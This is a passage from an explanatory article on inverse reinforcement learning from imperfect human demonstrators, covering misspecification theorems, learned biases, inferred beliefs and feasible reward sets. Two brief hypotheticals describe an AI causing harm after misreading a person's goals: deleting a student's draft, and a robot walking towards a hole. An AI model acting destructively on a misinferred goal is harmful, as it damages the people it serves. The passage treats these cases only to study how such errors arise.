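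If Alice were a program, the observer might settle the question by reading her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and stay in when it was above 50%, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and stay in when it was below 50%. But the observer would have to know what the program's variables stand for, and the same problem is much harder with a brain. With a human Alice, the observer could look at hands where she knew Bob's cards, but would have to assume she acts sensibly in those hands.

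### How wrong can the model be?

The observer has to assume some model of the demonstrator, so it matters how much harm a slightly wrong model does. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) studies this for an observer with unlimited data. Let R be the demonstrator's true reward, g the way the demonstrator actually turns rewards into policies, and f the observer's model of g. The observer sees the policy g(R) and infers some reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R). The inference is robust if R̂ is always close enough to R. The paper considers two standards of closeness: R̂ and R must have the same optimal policies, or they must rank all policies in the same order.

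The Boltzmann model meets the first standard, giving the right optimal policies, as long as the demonstrator takes every action with some probability and takes the best actions most often in every state. The errors can otherwise follow any pattern. Someone who goes round the rug 60% of the time and crosses it 40% of the time could be tired, careless or distracted, and the observer would still correctly infer that going round is better.

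A person whose most common action is a mistake violates this condition, as the learner at the fork did. By the second standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong value of β. A model that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no misspecification by either standard.

These results require the observer to know the demonstrator's discount rate and how the world works. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee nearly correct conclusions, though in 2023 Skalse and Abate had expected that it presumably would lead to them. The paper uses a distance between rewards called STARC, which is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

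Their theorem on discounting applies to any model f_γ whose predicted behaviour doesn't change under potential-based shaping with discount rate γ, including the optimal, Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models. If γ₁ ≠ γ₂, and the demonstrator's actions affect what happens next in at least one state, then f_γ₁ is not ε-robust to misspecification with f_γ₂ for any ε below 0.5. This means an observer who assumes γ₁ when the demonstrator uses γ₂ can't guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5. A reward that treats all policies as equally good has a distance of 0.5, so in the worst case the observer gains nothing from the data.

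Suppose a person can walk straight home for a reward of 0 or go by way of a shop. The shop route has one reward for reaching the shop and another for the walk home from there. The person's discount rate is 0.9, the shop route is worth −1 to them, and they follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, so they go straight home 73% of the time. An observer who knows β but assumes a discount rate of 0.91 finds that all three of these rewards fit perfectly:

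| Reward for reaching the shop | Reward for walking home from it | Value of the shop route at 0.91 | Value at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 90 | −100 | −1 | 0 |
| 181 | −200 | −1 | +1 |

With the third reward and the person's real discount rate, an agent would go to the shop, the opposite of what the person wants. An agent that planned with a discount rate of 0.91 would still go straight home, because its error would cancel the observer's. The observer's error matters when someone corrects the discount rate or uses the reward in a new situation.

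The third reward contains two huge amounts that nearly cancel, so a learner that favoured small rewards would never choose it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case, and that limiting the candidate rewards might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward remains among them.

Long sacrifices are a less contrived case, because they also combine a large burden with a large benefit. For the person who did 99 boring days of work, a discount rate of 0.99 implied a goal worth at least 170. An observer who assumes 0.98 would infer at least 319. An assistant that used 319 with the correct discount rate would consider up to 142 days of work worthwhile, although the person might not accept more than 99.

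A slightly wrong world model is just as dangerous in theory. Suppose two people walk on a slippery floor, where trying to step right moves them straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. The first person values each of these moves at 1. The second values the straight move at −1 and each diagonal move at 2. The average is 1 for both, so if the matching moves to the left have the opposite values, they behave identically. On a dry floor, where people step where they intend, the first wants to go right and the second left.

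Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed policy can be enough to mislead the observer. With β = 1, someone who values one option 0.01 more than another chooses it 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. An observer would need tens of thousands of choices to tell them apart. Confusing the two hardly matters if the person is nearly indifferent, but it might if they care a lot and have a very low β.

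### Learning a bias from examples

The most direct response is to learn the planner with a neural network. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who blames the missed deadline on hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. Shah and colleagues joke that an AI system with this model could delete the draft so the student could enjoy rewriting it.

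They assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough, because the reversed planner can also stay the same from task to task. They therefore also assume either that the observer knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

A network that imitates a planning algorithm receives a map and its rewards, and outputs a policy. If the rewards on some maps are known, the program first adjusts the network until it reproduces the person's behaviour on those maps. It then freezes the network and adjusts the rewards on new maps until the output matches the person's behaviour there. If no rewards are known, the program has to learn the planner and the rewards together, and it keeps the planner close to optimal to avoid the reversed solution.

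The simulated demonstrators had several biases. Some were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them, and some planned only a few steps ahead. Others discounted hyperbolically. Some of these headed for a large reward but gave in to the temptation of a smaller one on the way. Others foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it. An observer who assumed rational behaviour could easily conclude from this detour that the smaller reward was a penalty.

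Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and this reduced accuracy by far more than learning the bias improved it. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better than the learned one. A more accurate network might reduce the approximation error, which is separate from the obstacle that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. The extra assumptions had already dealt with that obstacle.

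The assumption of a constant planner is harder to repair. As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, people probably have different biases in different tasks. A planner learned from someone's cooking may be useless for understanding how they save money.

### Learning what the demonstrator believes

Some mistakes, such as the trip to the closed café, make sense once the observer knows what the person believed. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a way to infer such beliefs. They assume that the person's actions are nearly optimal according to an internal model T of how the world responds:

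$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

V is the value of the next state, including a bonus for randomness. Ordinary IRL sets T to the real world's dynamics and solves for R. Reddy and colleagues first give the person tasks with known rewards and solve for T. They then fix T and infer what the person wants in new tasks.

Suppose someone steers a robot with a joystick, not noticing that left and right are swapped. The target is on the left, so they push left, and the robot goes right. An observer who assumes the person understands the joystick concludes that the person wants to go right. But an observer who knows where the target is can infer that the person expected the robot to go left.

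One task isn't enough, because a belief that any action leads straight to the goal can explain all behaviour in a single task. For example, the person's push to the left also fits the belief that every movement of the joystick sends the robot left. A second task with a target on the right rules out that belief if the person now pushes right. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the candidate beliefs to those in which the person confuses the effects of real actions, which excludes beliefs in impossible movements.

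In a simulated grid world, the method recovered the demonstrator's beliefs accurately. Standard IRL could then infer the right rewards from demonstrations that would otherwise have misled it. Reddy and colleagues also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The recovered beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. An assistant program then used these beliefs to work out where a player was trying to go and took the action that would actually get them there.

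The method assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same. This is reasonable for an operator who has had some practice and still finds the controls awkward, but not for a beginner, who learns from every crash. In principle the program could infer beliefs and rewards together, but Reddy and colleagues found that this usually made the correct beliefs too difficult to learn. The estimate of T is also never exact, so Skalse and Abate's result on world models still applies, and the method has no worst-case guarantee even when it works well in practice.

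### When mistakes help

An observer can learn more from a mistake it understands than from a perfect decision. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of an optimistic person walking near a hole. A rational person steps away from the hole whatever the nearby rewards are worth, so the observer learns nothing about the rewards from that step. The optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which reward is larger.

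Suppose one prize is worth 4 and another 1, and the observer doesn't know which is which. Trying for either one carries a 40% chance of falling into the hole, which is worth −10. Going for the better prize is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6, so a rational person walks away. An optimist who believes the risk is 10% expects 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 from the better prize and −0.1 from the other. An observer who knows about the optimism can then infer which prize is better from a single move towards one of them.

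An observer who assumes the person judges the risk correctly wrongly concludes from the same move that the prize is worth more than 4/0.6 ≈ 6.7, the value needed to justify the risk. A robot that acted on this estimate might walk towards the hole on the person's behalf.

An irrationality helps the observer infer the goal only if it depends on what the demonstrator wants, as the optimist's mistake does. A person who goes round the rug out of habit would do so whatever they wanted, so even a perfect model of the habit would not help the observer infer their goal.

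### Estimating who is skilled

If several people demonstrate the same task, the observer can compare them. Beliaev and Pedarsani's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2025) belongs to a line of work that Kim and colleagues describe as estimating each demonstrator's expertise or level of noise. In the Boltzmann formula, this means giving each person their own β.

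The observer still can't separate one person's β from the size of their rewards, but can compare the βs of two people with the same reward function. If one goes round the rug 96% of the time and the other 58%, their log odds of going round it are about 3.1 and 0.31. The first person's β is therefore about ten times the second's, and the observer should give the first person's choices more weight. Nobody has to rank the demonstrators or assume that they improve.

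This still requires every β to be positive. If the observer allowed negative values, the data would fit equally well if both people had the objective −R and reliably acted against it. It also assumes that less skilled people make more random errors. If beginners all make the same mistake, the model may treat it as a shared preference. Kim and colleagues point out that fitting a likelihood in this way tends to assign high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, even if it isn't optimal.

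### Assuming only a limit on the shortfall

The last approach assumes a limit on the total return lost to errors, but nothing about the form of the errors. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) consider one optimal expert and several others, each known to fall short of the best return by at most some amount ξ. As in the work of Kim and colleagues, the observer keeps every reward function that fits, called the feasible reward set.

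Take a single choice between options A and B, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The expert chooses A, so r(A) ≥ r(B). Another person chooses B and is known to fall at most 0.1 short. Together, the two choices imply

$$0 \le r(A) - r(B) \le 0.1$$

The expert's choice alone is consistent with half of all possible pairs of rewards. Adding the second person's choice narrows this to 9.5%. The observer learns that B is nearly as good as A, which the expert's behaviour could never have shown.

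If the second person had also chosen A, the observer would have learned nothing new. The same is true if they had chosen B but were only known to be within 1 of the best, because no two rewards here can differ by more than 1. The most useful extra demonstrators are therefore those who behave very differently from the expert but do nearly as well.

In longer tasks, the limit on the total also limits the cost of individual actions. The cost of an action that the expert avoids can be at most

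$$\frac{\xi}{\text{expected visits to the state} \times \text{probability of the action there}}$$

where discounting reduces the weight of later visits. Suppose an amateur racing driver is within 1 of the professional's return, reaches a certain bend ten times after discounting, and brakes late there half the time. Then braking late once costs at most 1/(10 × 0.5) = 0.2. Poiani and colleagues also show that the observer may need much more data if the other demonstrators act very randomly, because their individual actions are then rare and hard to estimate.

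Kim and colleagues remove the need for an optimal expert. Suppose one person chooses A and is within 0.2 of the best, while another chooses B and is within 0.1. Then

$$-0.2 \le r(A) - r(B) \le 0.1$$

The observer can't tell which option is better, but knows that choosing B loses at most 0.1 and choosing A loses at most 0.2. These limits rule out a large preference in either direction, including the preference a reversed planner would need if the true difference were large enough.

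A reward of 0.5 for both options still satisfies these conditions, because limits on the shortfall never exclude a reward that treats everything as equally good. Kim and colleagues choose from the set by picking the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline known to be bad, such as acting at random.

*Assuming Monotonic Progress When Inferring Objectives from Demonstrations* tested this in a 20 × 20 grid world with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. In one experiment, each demonstrator knew about only one portal, so all of them performed badly. Under the reward inferred from one demonstrator, the truly best behaviour fell 0.389 short of optimal. With 20 demonstrators, the shortfall dropped to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL it hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method kept fitting the mistakes most demonstrators shared.

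In a second experiment, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, until the 20th knew them all. The shortfall dropped from 0.428 to 0.002 with the feasible set and from 0.594 to 0.330 with maximum entropy. Kim and colleagues gave every demonstrator a β of 1, even when their skills differed widely, so this comparison doesn't test expertise estimation.

A similar pattern appeared with a small language model solving arithmetic problems with five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool correctly and made mistakes with the other four. The trained model compared correct answers with nearly correct ones. With data from all five demonstrators, it preferred the correct answer 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32% across the different numbers of demonstrators, worse than guessing, apparently because it had learned to rank the mistakes higher.

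If nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them, while checking how well the result performs and whether any reward still satisfies every limit. The second check can't detect a mistake that everyone makes. If A is better but both people choose B, the observer can tighten both limits to zero without contradiction and conclude that B is best. The observer could discover the error if someone with their own tight limit chose A, or through a test in which it already knew the goal.
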